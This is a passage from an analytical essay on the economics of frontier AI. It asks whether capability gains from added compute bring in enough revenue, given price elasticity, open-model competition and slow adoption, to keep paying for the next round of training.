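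The premise about capability therefore can't show on its own that the loop fades. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends measures such as usage and willingness to pay, which are slower and harder to collect than benchmark scores but generally more meaningful. For the revenue loop, willingness to pay is clearly a better measure than ECI, because a company needs money to buy its next chips.

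### How an exponential cancels a logarithm

Suppose that ten times the compute adds 10 points and that every 10 points multiply revenue by *m*, instead of adding a fixed sum. Then

*R* = *R*<sub>0</sub> × *m*<sup>log₁₀ *C*</sup> = *R*<sub>0</sub> × *C*<sup>log₁₀ *m*</sup>

where *R*<sub>0</sub> is revenue at one unit of compute. The exponential has cancelled the logarithm and left a power law, with a constant loop gain of log₁₀ *m* through training. If 10 points double revenue, the gain is 0.3. If they multiply it by five, the gain is 0.7, and if they multiply it by ten, the gain is 1. Reaching 1 through better models alone would take about 26% more revenue for each ECI point, or somewhere between 19% and 39% given the spread among the Llama families.

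The disagreement is therefore about how steeply revenue rises with capability, which can't be determined from scaling laws. Ben West, replying to Ord in the discussion thread, considers a case where a task that takes a person twice as long is worth exactly twice as much. The earlier estimates imply that doubling task length takes about three times the training compute, so revenue would grow more slowly than compute, and the gain through training would be between 0.6 and 0.7. West thinks this assumption about task value is implausibly simple.

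Revenue might rise faster than that if customers care about thresholds. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* tentatively suggests that a $100,000 query might solve an open research problem that a $100 query couldn't. Lewis gives the example of football, where the greatest players earn far more than ordinary professionals despite being only slightly better at anything easily measured, such as running speed.

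Better scores did not make GPT-4.5 a commercial success. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that OpenAI discontinued the model even though its technical gains were consistent with scaling laws. Customers may still have been willing to pay for more capability but found it elsewhere at a better price. GPT-4.5 ranks well above GPT-4o in Ho and colleagues' scores, but below o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI had already released.

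### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The 2020 and 2022 laws describe pretraining, but much of the progress since late 2024 has come from two other uses of compute. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, usually ones with checkable answers, and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. In inference scaling, a trained model uses more compute on each task, typically by writing out a longer chain of reasoning. Since reasoning models appeared, the best ECI score among models without these methods has risen 6 points a year, while the best score overall has risen more than twice as fast.

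Reinforcement learning seems to follow a different kind of curve from pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the share of problems solved, *P*, with an S-curve in the logarithm of compute:

*P*(*C*) = *P*<sub>0</sub> + (*P*<sub>max</sub> − *P*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (*C*<sub>mid</sub>/*C*)<sup>*B*</sup>)

Performance starts at *P*<sub>0</sub>, makes half its total gain by the time compute reaches *C*<sub>mid</sub>, and levels off at *P*<sub>max</sub>. *B* sets the steepness. If *B* is 1, ten times *C*<sub>mid</sub> gives 91% of the possible gain, and another tenfold increase adds only 8 percentage points. The ceiling again comes partly from the unit of measurement, since no model can solve more than 100% of a fixed set of problems.

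According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), most training runs end long before the plateau, and a straight line in the logarithm of compute then fits about as well as a curve that levels off. The paper's forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute for mathematics and less reliable for coding and planning, so they are little help to a company deciding whether to pay for ten times the compute.

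In his 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord argues that reinforcement learning gives much worse returns than other uses of compute. In OpenAI's o1 chart, 100 times the inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, but 100 times the reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. The jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about 100 times the pretraining compute, and Ord estimates that an equally large jump would take a million times the reinforcement learning compute.

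The early gains from reinforcement learning required little extra compute because companies had been using almost none for it. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute between o1 and its successor o3 raised total training compute by less than a tenth. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord thought in October 2025 that the leading companies were close to that point.

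Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, the charts contain few data points, and changing the algorithm more than doubled the slope in one much smaller experiment. These are good reasons not to rely on the exact figure, but they do less to weaken the general point that reinforcement learning delivered large gains for little added compute only while it was a small share of the total.

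By February 2026, Ord expected extra compute to become roughly half as important to AI progress, and progress to slow appreciably from 2027. The ECI's steady rise up to September 2026 is weak evidence against his forecast, because he expected only a slight slowdown in 2026.

The difference between training and inference matters as much to the revenue loop as the slope does. A company pays once to train a better model, but it pays for longer reasoning every time a customer uses it. If each task takes three times as much reasoning, the same chips can serve only a third as many tasks. Epoch AI expects this burden to be temporary, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability has been falling very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. For example, an OpenAI model used 43 million tokens (pieces of text) to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in April 2025,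 and a later one used 5 million that December. OpenAI charged more per token for the later model, so the cost fell only about threefold.

### More copies of a better model

The self-limiting argument covers only how compute improves a model, not the extra copies that more chips can run. Epoch AI's train-once, deploy-many argument includes both. Its example compares four hypothetical models, A to D, with compute in units of 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations and output relative to model A.

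| Model | Training compute | Inference compute | Total compute | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Model B is model A with twice as many copies. Model C has twice the training, which doubles the output from each unit of inference compute. Model D combines both changes, so it produces four times the output of model A with twice the total compute.

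The result depends on *c*, the exponent on training compute in Epoch AI's formula for output. The table sets *c* to 1, but in general, doubling both training and inference compute multiplies output by 2<sup>1+*c*</sup>. Ord cites estimates that a 100-fold increase in training compute is worth about as much as a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. This implies that *c* is 1.5 and that doubling both would multiply output by 5.7. If *c* were 0.5, output would still rise 2.8-fold.

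The tradeoff's limited range matters less if a company always doubles both kinds of compute, because their ratio then stays the same and the tradeoff only has to work near that ratio. Epoch AI still expects the gains to stop eventually, because every piece of output needs some minimum amount of computation.

Epoch AI's example sets falling prices aside, but a simple formula can include them. Suppose that a 1% price cut sells *e*% more work. If output grows with compute to the power 1 + *c* and the company sells all of it, its loop gain from training and serving together is

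θ = (1 + *c*) × (1 − 1/*e*)

With *c* = 1 and *e* = 1.5, selling four times the output means cutting the price by 60%. Revenue then rises by only 59%, and the loop gain is 0.67. With *e* = 2, the price halves, revenue doubles and the gain is exactly 1. With *e* = 3, the gain is 1.33. If *e* is 1 or less, extra output brings in no extra revenue, however strong the technical returns.

This formula assumes that a better model only makes the same work cheaper. It will understate the gain if the new model can do jobs that no number of copies of the old one could do, and overstate it if rivals expand at the same time and push prices down further. A chip shortage would also raise the gain for a while, because a company with customers waiting can sell its extra output without cutting prices much. Epoch AI's example assumes something close to this, and in May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for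 tokens was growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply them.

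## How capability gains turn into revenue

Scaling laws don't show how much more customers will pay for a better model. When a company sells a model's work by the token, its revenue is the product of four numbers:

revenue = customers × jobs per customer × tokens per job × price per token

A better model can change all four, sometimes by lowering them. Coding agents are the best example from 2025 and 2026. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, uses a model to read a customer's code, edit it, run tests and correct its own mistakes. Earlier coding assistants mostly suggested the next few lines of code.

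### What a better coding agent sells

The simplest revenue gain comes from jobs that the old model couldn't do. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for its September 2026 model, reports that Astra scored 64% on a set of database migrations in the company's own tests, up from 43% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A firm with migrations that Sol couldn't do had no reason to buy tokens for them, but it might now.

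The agent could already do other jobs, but it failed too often for anyone to hand them over. If an engineer has to check every line, the agent saves little time, and the customer may spend almost nothing on it until its reliability crosses some threshold. OpenAI claims that users can delegate to Astra with more confidence. OpenAI has a commercial interest in saying this, but customers who believed it would probably give Astra more jobs.

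Longer jobs should also bring in more revenue, because an agent that works for eight hours uses more tokens than one that works for ten minutes. But better models often need fewer tokens for the same job. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, found that Astra used a third as many tokens per coding task as Sol. Astra's price per token was 2.5 times as high, and a task cost $7.09, about 15% more than with Sol. (Those two ratios alone would imply a lower cost per task than Sol's. The difference is presumably because different kinds of token have different prices.) If customers had given Astra only the jobs they used to give Sol, OpenAI would have earned about 15% more from them. Any larger increase had to come from more jobs or more customers.

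Some of those customers may come from rivals. Astra tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's coding index and cost about 40% less per task. A customer who switches to Astra for the lower price adds to OpenAI's revenue even if total spending on coding agents falls. In some markets, a small performance lead is enough to win all the revenue. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract that goes to whichever model performs best. Taking customers from rivals can raise one company's loop gain, but it does much less for the industry as a whole, and price competition limits how much any company keeps.

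Subscriptions weaken the link between use and revenue. ChatGPT's paid plans included Astra within their existing allowances, so a subscriber who used it more paid nothing extra until the allowance ran out.

A better agent's value to its users depends partly on how much more they produce with it. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, tracks "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. An uplift of 1.25 means an engineer produces 25% more than without AI, and an uplift of 4 means 300% more. If customers' willingness to pay were proportional to this extra output, it would have risen twelvefold.

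The two survey figures aren't directly comparable, because the earlier one is a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the later one is a geometric mean. The AI Futures Project also thinks that staff probably overestimate their uplift. A study by METR found uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, although METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Together, these figures imply that AI increases output per engineer by between 4% and 300%.

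### Fitting revenue to capability

One way round the problem is to look at total revenue. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project fitted an exponential curve to the relationship between the ECI and the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points:

*R* = *R*<sub>0</sub> × 10<sup>(*E* − *E*<sub>0</sub>)/15</sup>

Here *E* is the best ECI score, and *R*<sub>0</sub> is revenue when the score was *E*<sub>0</sub>. Each additional point goes with about 17% more revenue. This is less than the 26% per point needed for a loop gain of 1 through better models, and less than the 19% needed if capability rose with compute as fast as in the steepest of the Llama families.

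The fit can also give an estimate of θ without the Llama data. The AI Futures Project models the ECI as a straight line in the logarithm of effective compute, and puts its current growth at 15 points a year. Suppose effective compute grows by *X* factors of ten a year. Each factor of ten then adds 15/*X* points, which multiplies revenue by 10<sup>1/*X*</sup>. In a power law, ten times the compute multiplies revenue by 10<sup>θ</sup>, so

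θ = 1/*X*

If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve about threefold, *X* is roughly 1.1 and θ is about 0.9. If algorithms improve tenfold instead, *X* is 1.6 and θ is about 0.6. Faster algorithmic progress lowers the estimate of θ because it means the same rise in revenue took a larger increase in effective compute.

By this method, θ is above 1 only if effective compute grows less than tenfold a year. Ho and colleagues' range for algorithmic progress, from none to 50-fold a year, allows for that. With no algorithmic progress, *X* would be 0.6 and θ about 1.7. But then each tenfold increase in compute would have to add 25 ECI points, whereas the Llama families gained only 7 to 13. Combining those gains with the revenue fit gives a θ between about 0.5 and 0.9. A value below 1 therefore seems more likely, as long as the revenue curve is right.

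The forecasters caution that the curve ignores other causes of revenue growth, such as changes in the share of compute that goes to inference and in the profit margin on inference. Even with those held fixed, they add, revenue might not be an exponential function of the ECI.

They try to allow for these problems by judgement. Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, but they expect it to slow soon and use 5- to 7-fold as their median estimate of its current growth rate. Their concern about inference makes some slowdown plausible. For example, a company that raised the share of its compute serving customers from 20% to 60% could triple its sales without a better model, but it couldn't triple that share again. If the ECI keeps rising by 15 points a year, slower revenue growth means a lower θ:

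| Revenue growth per year | θ if *X* = 1.1 | θ if *X* = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 7-fold | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| 5-fold | 0.64 | 0.44 |

### Why the slope isn't a clean estimate

If the ECI rises 15 points a year, tenfold revenue growth per 15 points is the same as tenfold growth per year. Any other quantity that grew steadily over the same period, such as the number of chips serving customers or the number of businesses that had learned to use AI, would therefore fit revenue about as well as the ECI does.

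Growth in serving capacity and growth in adoption distort the estimate in different ways. Revenue pays for many of the chips that serve customers, so the revenue those chips add counts toward the loop gain, but not toward the part that comes from better models. Adoption belongs in *A*, the term for everything that affects revenue apart from compute, at least when customers would have adopted the product anyway.

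Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose revenue grows tenfold in a year, *X* is 1.1, and adoption alone would have doubled revenue. Suppose also the company has four times as many chips serving customers and, as in the Halden example, 1% more serving capacity brings in 0.3% more revenue. The extra chips then multiply revenue by 4<sup>0.3</sup>, or about 1.5. Better models account for the remaining factor of 3.3, which implies a gain of 0.47 through training. Adding the 0.3 from serving gives a total of 0.77, compared with the 0.9 taken directly from the fit. If adoption alone would have tripled revenue, the total would be 0.61.

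Causation also runs the other way, as Ord suspects it did at OpenAI, because higher revenue pays for the training compute that raises a company's ECI score. (Announced run rates are a further source of error.)

Other biases make the estimate too low. Customers take time to reorganise their work around a new model, so some of the revenue it causes may arrive after its successor comes out. The leading company's better models would also probably have earned it more if its rivals had not improved over the same period. It is hard to say whether these biases outweigh the ones that make the estimate too high.

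### Experiments with people using AI

A randomised experiment can remove many of these confusions, because the people using a better model are otherwise similar to those using a worse one. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) recruited 300 professional translators for 1,800 short tasks and randomly gave them one of 13 models or no AI. Translators earned a bonus for work that expert graders scored at 6 or more out of 7. When their model was trained with ten times the compute, they finished 12.3% faster, scored 0.18 standard deviations higher and earned 16.1% more per minute.

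The time savings give a rough limit on what an employer would pay. A translation took about 601 seconds without AI and 414 seconds with a model, averaged over all 13 models. With ten times the compute, the time with a model would fall by 12.3%, or 51 seconds, which would raise the total saving by 27%, from 187 seconds to 238. If employers paid the full value of the time saved and the number of translations stayed the same, revenue would also rise by 27%. That is an elasticity of only about 0.1, compared with 0.6 to 0.9 from the ECI fit.

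The gains were also uneven. Translators who were slow on an initial test without AI saved 21.1% of their time for each tenfold increase in compute, but fast translators saved only 4.9%. Employers of fast translators might therefore have little reason to pay for a better model.

Merali's second *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* paper (2025) used a similar design with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, whose tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Access to any model raised base earnings per minute by 81%. Each year of progress in the models cut task time by about 8%, and each tenfold increase in training compute cut it by about 6%. The compute estimate is weak, because if compute had no effect, chance alone would produce a result at least that large about 31% of the time.

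Quality rose with compute only when models did the analytical tasks alone. Ten times the compute then raised their average grade by about half a point out of 7, and the best models scored above 6. People working alone averaged 3.5, and people working with AI averaged about 4.3, whichever model they had. People improved the drafts of weak models but made those of the strongest models worse. A grade of 5 doubled their pay, so many people with a strong model would have earned more by submitting its draft unchanged.

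An employer willing to delegate the whole job would get the full improvement from a better model, while one whose staff rewrite all of the AI's output would get little extra quality and might not pay much for it. This could partly explain why the experimental elasticity is so far below the one from company revenue, which includes spending on delegated work. Another possible reason is that both experiments fixed the number of users and tasks, while much of the companies' growth probably came from new users and from existing users finding more for AI to do.

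Merali's results may also understate the value of agents. AI raised total earnings by $1.58 a minute on analytical tasks but by only $0.34 on tasks that required several outside tools, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Participants had a text-only chatbot with limited access to tools, so they couldn't use the models as people use Claude Code or Codex. Nobody in either experiment had to buy a model, so the results show only how much time a customer might save. The value of that time limits the price a company can charge but doesn't determine it.

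### When delegation starts to pay

Suppose a customer lets an agent try a job once, checks the result, and has a person do the job if the result isn't good enough. Let *h* be the cost of having a person do it, *r* the cost of checking, *f* the agent's fee and *p* the chance that the work is acceptable. The expected cost of delegating is *f* + *r* + (1 − *p*)*h*, which is less than *h* when

*p* > (*f* + *r*)/*h*

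Suppose a day of programming costs $800 and having an agent attempt the same work costs $10. If checking the result costs $150, delegation saves money on average once the agent succeeds more than 20% of the time. If the code handles payments and checking costs $600, the threshold rises to about 76%. The risk that checking misses a mistake would raise it further.

The most the customer would pay the agent is *ph* − *r*. When checking costs $150, that is $10 at a success rate of 20%, $90 at 30% and $170 at 40%. Every ten percentage points add $80, but going from 20% to 30%, just above the threshold, multiplies the maximum fee by nine, while going from 80% to 90% raises it by only 16%.

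Revenue from one kind of job can therefore rise quickly and then flatten, even when capability improves steadily. Total revenue is smoother because jobs have different thresholds. It can keep growing exponentially if each improvement in capability makes a larger amount of work worth delegating than the last one did. The AI Futures Project's curve depends on something like this continuing, but growth could slow if the remaining jobs are small, hard to check or cheap for a person to do.

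Two benchmarks give some idea of how often delegated work succeeds. The more favourable one is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which contains 1,320 tasks that experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote based on their own work. An average task takes an expert seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared the models' work with a human expert's, mostly without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original study, won or tied 47.6% of the time. The best model has since reached roughly 74%.

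Patwardhan and colleagues analysed several ways of using the models, including letting the model try repeatedly before a person takes over, and found potential savings in both time and money. Grading a comparison took a little over an hour. By a rough calculation, if checking took one hour and the agent's fee were negligible, delegation would be worthwhile at any success rate above about 14%. It would cut the expected time from 7 hours to 4.7 at a success rate of 47.6%, and to 2.8 at 74%. This counts only wins and ties as acceptable work, which may be too strict, since a customer can often use a report that is slightly worse than an expert's.

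In other ways, GDPval makes the models look more capable than they would be at work. Each task comes with full instructions and all the files the model needs, so the model doesn't have to ask a colleague what the client meant. Performance falls when the instructions leave out context. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI to become more useful as scores on such benchmarks rise, but warn that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do a whole job.

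A higher overall capability score doesn't guarantee better work of this kind either. Astra scored 6 points higher than Sol on Artificial Analysis's general index, but on the firm's own version of GDPval, its Elo rating, a measure based on head-to-head comparisons, was about 45 points lower. Under the usual Elo formula, that gap means graders would prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time. Astra may have stopped too early, since it took 24 turns per task while Sol took 45.

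### Jobs that clients paid for

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much harder test, which measures how well AI agents do real freelance projects, including architecture, video and web apps. The 240 projects took freelancers 29 hours and cost $633 on average, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

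When the benchmark launched, the best agent passed on only 2.5% of projects. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, the highest result so far. Better models explain only part of the increase, because the testers also gave the agents more professional software, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise their work. They also raised the spending limit from $30 per project to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5.

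Those limits allow an estimate of whether a client would want to pay. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 on a project of average price, it would need to succeed 24% of the time to be worth trying, even if checking the work were free. Its actual success rate was lower. Opus 4.8, with its $50 limit, would need to succeed about 8% of the time, and it achieved 8.3%. Fable 5 could therefore be the worse purchase, even though it succeeded almost twice as often. The calculation is pessimistic for Fable 5 because most projects finished without reaching the limit, but a client would also have to pay someone to check the work.

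In the Remote Labor Index, success rates didn't fall as projects got longer, which also complicates the idea that customers simply pay for longer tasks. Current models can finish some digital art or coding that would take a person hours, but they fail at quick jobs such as transcribing music or testing a real-time game. A model's time horizon for coding may therefore be a poor guide to how much revenue it can bring in from other work.

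Even when a project succeeds, the AI company may earn less than the freelancer charged. Clients paid the $633 when a person had to do the work, and they would expect to pay less once several AI companies could do it. Clients may also spend the money on something else. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects, so some of the spending that AI encourages still goes to people.

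However, a client may need an agent for only some kinds of project. When the Remote Labor Index launched, agents succeeded mostly at audio work, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. A client who needed only those could have found an agent worth paying for while the average success rate was still 2.5%.

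## How much of the value AI companies keep

A developer may collect only a small part of what its model's work is worth, even when the model does the job well. A customer who saves $1,000 by using a model might pay $10 or $900 for it, depending mostly on what else could do the job. The $1,000 is the value the model creates, the payment is the developer's revenue, and the difference is the customer's surplus. The developer can spend only the revenue on chips, so a very useful model may still bring in little money for more compute.

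*Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) describes a case where most of the value may go to companies other than the AI developer. OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed experiments on protein production, and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran them in its automated laboratory. The two companies reported a 40% cut in production costs for one protein system, and Ginkgo now sells a product based on the work. Neither has disclosed whether OpenAI gets a share of the sales. Peterson draws on an older idea from the economics of innovation, that the profit from an invention often goes to whoever owns the factories or distribution networks needed to sell it.

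AI companies also depend on other firms to distribute their products. In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud companies' marketplaces, which charged fees of about 16% on those sales. Anthropic counted the full sales as revenue, so about 7.6% of its reported revenue went to the marketplaces.

### When a lower price brings in more money

Suppose Halden, the invented AI company, sells reviews of legal contracts. Its customers have 100,000 contracts a month, and the value of a review to them is spread evenly between $0 and $100 across those contracts. Customers buy a review whenever it is worth more to them than the price.

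| Price | Reviews sold | Revenue | Customers' surplus | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | 20,000 | $1.6 million | $0.2 million | $1.8 million |
| $60 | 40,000 | $2.4 million | $0.8 million | $3.2 million |
| $40 | 60,000 | $2.4 million | $1.8 million | $4.2 million |
| $20 | 80,000 | $1.6 million | $3.2 million | $4.8 million |

Cutting the price from $80 to $60 doubles sales, so revenue rises by half. Cutting it from $40 to $20 increases sales by only a third, so revenue falls by a third, even though the model now creates more value than at any other price in the table. Halden's share of that value drops from 57% to 33%.

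The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity sold rises when the price falls by 1%. A price cut raises revenue if the elasticity is above 1, when demand is called elastic, and lowers revenue if it is below 1. Halden's customers have an elasticity of 4 at a price of $80, 1 at $50 and 0.25 at $20. Elasticity falls with the price because at low prices the customers with valuable contracts are already buying, and the remaining contracts are hardly worth reviewing. A better model could make demand elastic again by doing jobs that the old one couldn't.

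### How buyers of models respond to price

The best available estimates of this elasticity come from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one interface. Simply comparing prices with usage would make buyers look less sensitive to price than they are, because good models tend to be both expensive and popular.

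To get round this, Demirer and colleagues looked at open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model so that any company with enough chips can run it. Several companies may host the same model at different prices but with much the same quality. The data had 32,539 observations, each covering one model at one host on one day.

The estimated elasticity was 0.55 with no adjustment for differences between models. It rose to 1.08 when comparing hosts of the same model, and to 1.11 after also adjusting for lasting differences between hosts and daily swings in each model's popularity. The last estimate has a standard error of 0.22, so the data are consistent with values from about 0.7 to 1.5.

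For the whole market, the elasticity is probably lower than 1.11. When one host cuts its price, many of its new customers come from other hosts of the same model, which wouldn't happen if every host cut its price. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically. Demirer and colleagues conclude that lower prices are unlikely to raise total spending in the short run.

An elasticity this close to 1 would make the revenue loop weak. With an elasticity of 1.11 and *c* = 1, the earlier formula for training and serving together gives a loop gain of only 0.2, and a lower elasticity would reduce the gain further.

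But an estimate from day-to-day price changes is a poor guide to how demand responds over several years, because firms need time to redesign operations such as customer service around cheaper tokens. The estimate also comes from open-weight models rather than the ones that earn OpenAI and Anthropic most of their money. Demirer and colleagues leave open the possibility that demand is much more elastic over longer periods.

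According to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), OpenRouter's traffic rose from about 5 trillion tokens a week in spring 2025 to over 31 trillion in late May 2026, or roughly 15% a month. Agents overtook people as the main source of traffic around the start of February 2026, and they use about fifteen times as many tokens per request. Cheaper tokens must have helped make such agents affordable, but better models made them possible, so the growth doesn't cleanly measure price elasticity.

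Token volume can also grow much faster than revenue. Peterson cites data from the cloud platform Vercel, where OpenAI's token volume nearly doubled from June to July 2026 while the value of those tokens at published prices rose by only about 15%. The average price per token must have fallen by roughly 42%. If lower prices caused all the growth in volume, the price elasticity of demand would be about 1.3. But if demand on Vercel was already growing by 15% a month, as it was on OpenRouter, revenue would have risen just as much with no price change, and the elasticity would be 1.

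### How long a lead lasts

How much a developer can charge depends on the customer's next best option. Suppose a job is worth $100 to a customer when Halden's model does it. An open-weight model costs $5 to use for the same job, but its slightly worse result is worth only $90. The open model would leave the customer $85 better off, so Halden can charge at most $15. Once the open model is just as good, Halden can charge at most $5. The job is still worth $100, but the customer now keeps $10 that Halden could have charged before.

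This kind of competition has increased quickly. The number of companies hosting models on OpenRouter rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, and more than 20 of them served some of the most popular open models. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with the same benchmark scores. They also found that the lowest price for a model as capable as GPT-4 fell a thousandfold in two years, halving about every two and a half months.

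Prices fall much more slowly for a given grade of product than for a given level of capability. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), the price of economy models halves every 1.1 years and that of mid-tier models every 1.55 years, while flagship prices show no clear downward trend. Models in each grade keep improving, so a new flagship can cost as much as its predecessor did even as the predecessor's capabilities become almost free.

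In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 ECI points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The lag is longer in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber tasks and about seven months for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

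These lags suggest that if a developer stopped improving its models, within about six months it would find it hard to charge a premium for general work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. A customer who needs only those tasks has little reason to keep paying extra for a closed model that is better at other things.

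Still, many customers pay for closed models when a much cheaper open model scores as well on benchmarks. Open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens reached about 45% in August 2025 but fell to 25% by December. If open models' tokens cost a tenth as much as closed models' tokens, they made up only about 3% of spending in December. Customers may care about support or privacy, or the benchmarks may not measure differences that matter in daily work.

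*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) gives an example involving two closed models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens and scored 60% on a coding benchmark, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 73%. Developers on OpenRouter nevertheless used Claude more in the weeks after Gemini's release. Brand, better integration with coding tools or some unmeasured difference in quality could explain this. An AI company with such loyal users can keep charging a premium for a while after losing its technical lead.

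### Whether each release renews the premium

A developer that keeps releasing better models can keep charging frontier prices, even as the prices of its older models collapse. Customers can spend the savings on the newer models.

OpenRouter's data for 2025 fit this account well. The average price customers paid stayed close to $1 per million prompt tokens (the text a customer sends to a model), although any fixed level of capability got much cheaper. The token-weighted median score of the models they used rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on an Artificial Analysis index. None of the ten most popular models in December had existed in February. Developers of closed models rarely cut the price of an existing model, and they often launch new versions at about the price of the old ones.

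But many customers don't buy the best model. In December 2025, models scoring about 0.6 or less produced 90% of the tokens, while the best model scored above 0.7. People doing translation used models with an average score of 0.32, compared with 0.51 for programmers. Translation users paid $0.17 per million prompt tokens, while people working on search engine optimisation paid $1.40. A new flagship model may therefore renew the premium an AI company can charge programmers, but make little difference to what it earns from translation.

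A better model can renew a company's price premium without increasing it. Anthropic launched Claude 4 Sonnet at almost the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and usage of the older model fell by about as much as usage of the new one rose. Customers who switched got a better model for about the same money, so at first they received nearly all of the value of the improvement.

The release may still have been worth a great deal to Anthropic if those customers would otherwise have left, because keeping revenue counts towards the loop gain as much as adding new revenue does.

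New models seem to take customers from rivals less often than one might expect. Fradkin used daily data from January to April 2025 to study how usage shifted after the launches of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.7 mainly replaced Claude 3.5, with no obvious loss of usage for other companies. Usage of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap and fast model well short of the frontier, soon passed that of comparable models without a visible drop in any of them. Fradkin interprets this as the market expanding, and argues that the models are different enough for several developers to keep some pricing power.

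Demirer and colleagues saw the same pattern when xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025. This is better evidence about usage than about revenue, because the model was free in one popular coding app. Developers could also use an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro for free. The method also attributes any sudden change around the release date to the new model, even if a large app happened to join OpenRouter the same week.

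Demirer and colleagues found that OpenRouter's total token volume stayed close to its trend after major launches other than Grok's, which suggests that better models don't quickly bring in a lot of new work. The effect may take longer to appear because customers need time to find uses for a new model, and frequent releases could blend the resulting increases into a smooth curve. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* suggests that some customers stay with older models because testing a replacement is expensive or they have built their product around the old one. These obstacles to switching slow the spread of a new model, but they also protect its developer's revenue once customers have adopted it.

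### Slow adoption

According to US Census Bureau survey data in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 18% of US firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Firms expected the share to reach 22% within six months. At that pace, the number of firms using AI would grow by about 50% a year, far more slowly than the leading developers' revenue. Much of the revenue growth must therefore have come from elsewhere, most likely existing customers spending more.

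Low adoption is mainly a reason to think some revenue is delayed rather than lost, but wider adoption could add only a limited amount. The firms already using AI employ 32% of workers. If every other firm adopted it and spent as much per employee, revenue from US firms would roughly triple. A developer whose revenue grows fivefold a year triples it in about eight months. After that, revenue could keep growing that fast only if each customer spent more.

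There seems to be room for that, because 57% of the firms using AI use it in three or fewer functions. Peterson cites OpenAI data showing that firms already on ChatGPT Enterprise in June 2025 were producing about four times as many output tokens by March 2026. They pay by subscription, though, so their bills may have grown much less than their usage.

Surveys of executives give much higher adoption figures than the Census does. The Atlanta Fed (2026), a regional branch of the US central bank, puts the share of US firms using AI at 78%. The Census figure gives a small shop the same weight as a large bank, which probably explains part of the gap. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the Census share is 50% to 60%.

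Some of the missing adoption may be permanent. A bank that wants a customer service chatbot must first adapt a model to its own data. MIT FutureTech describes research in which such fixed costs make automation unprofitable for tasks that a firm does only occasionally, even if AI is cheaper each time. Better models could reduce the setup work, but a developer would be wrong to count every task its model can do as a future sale.

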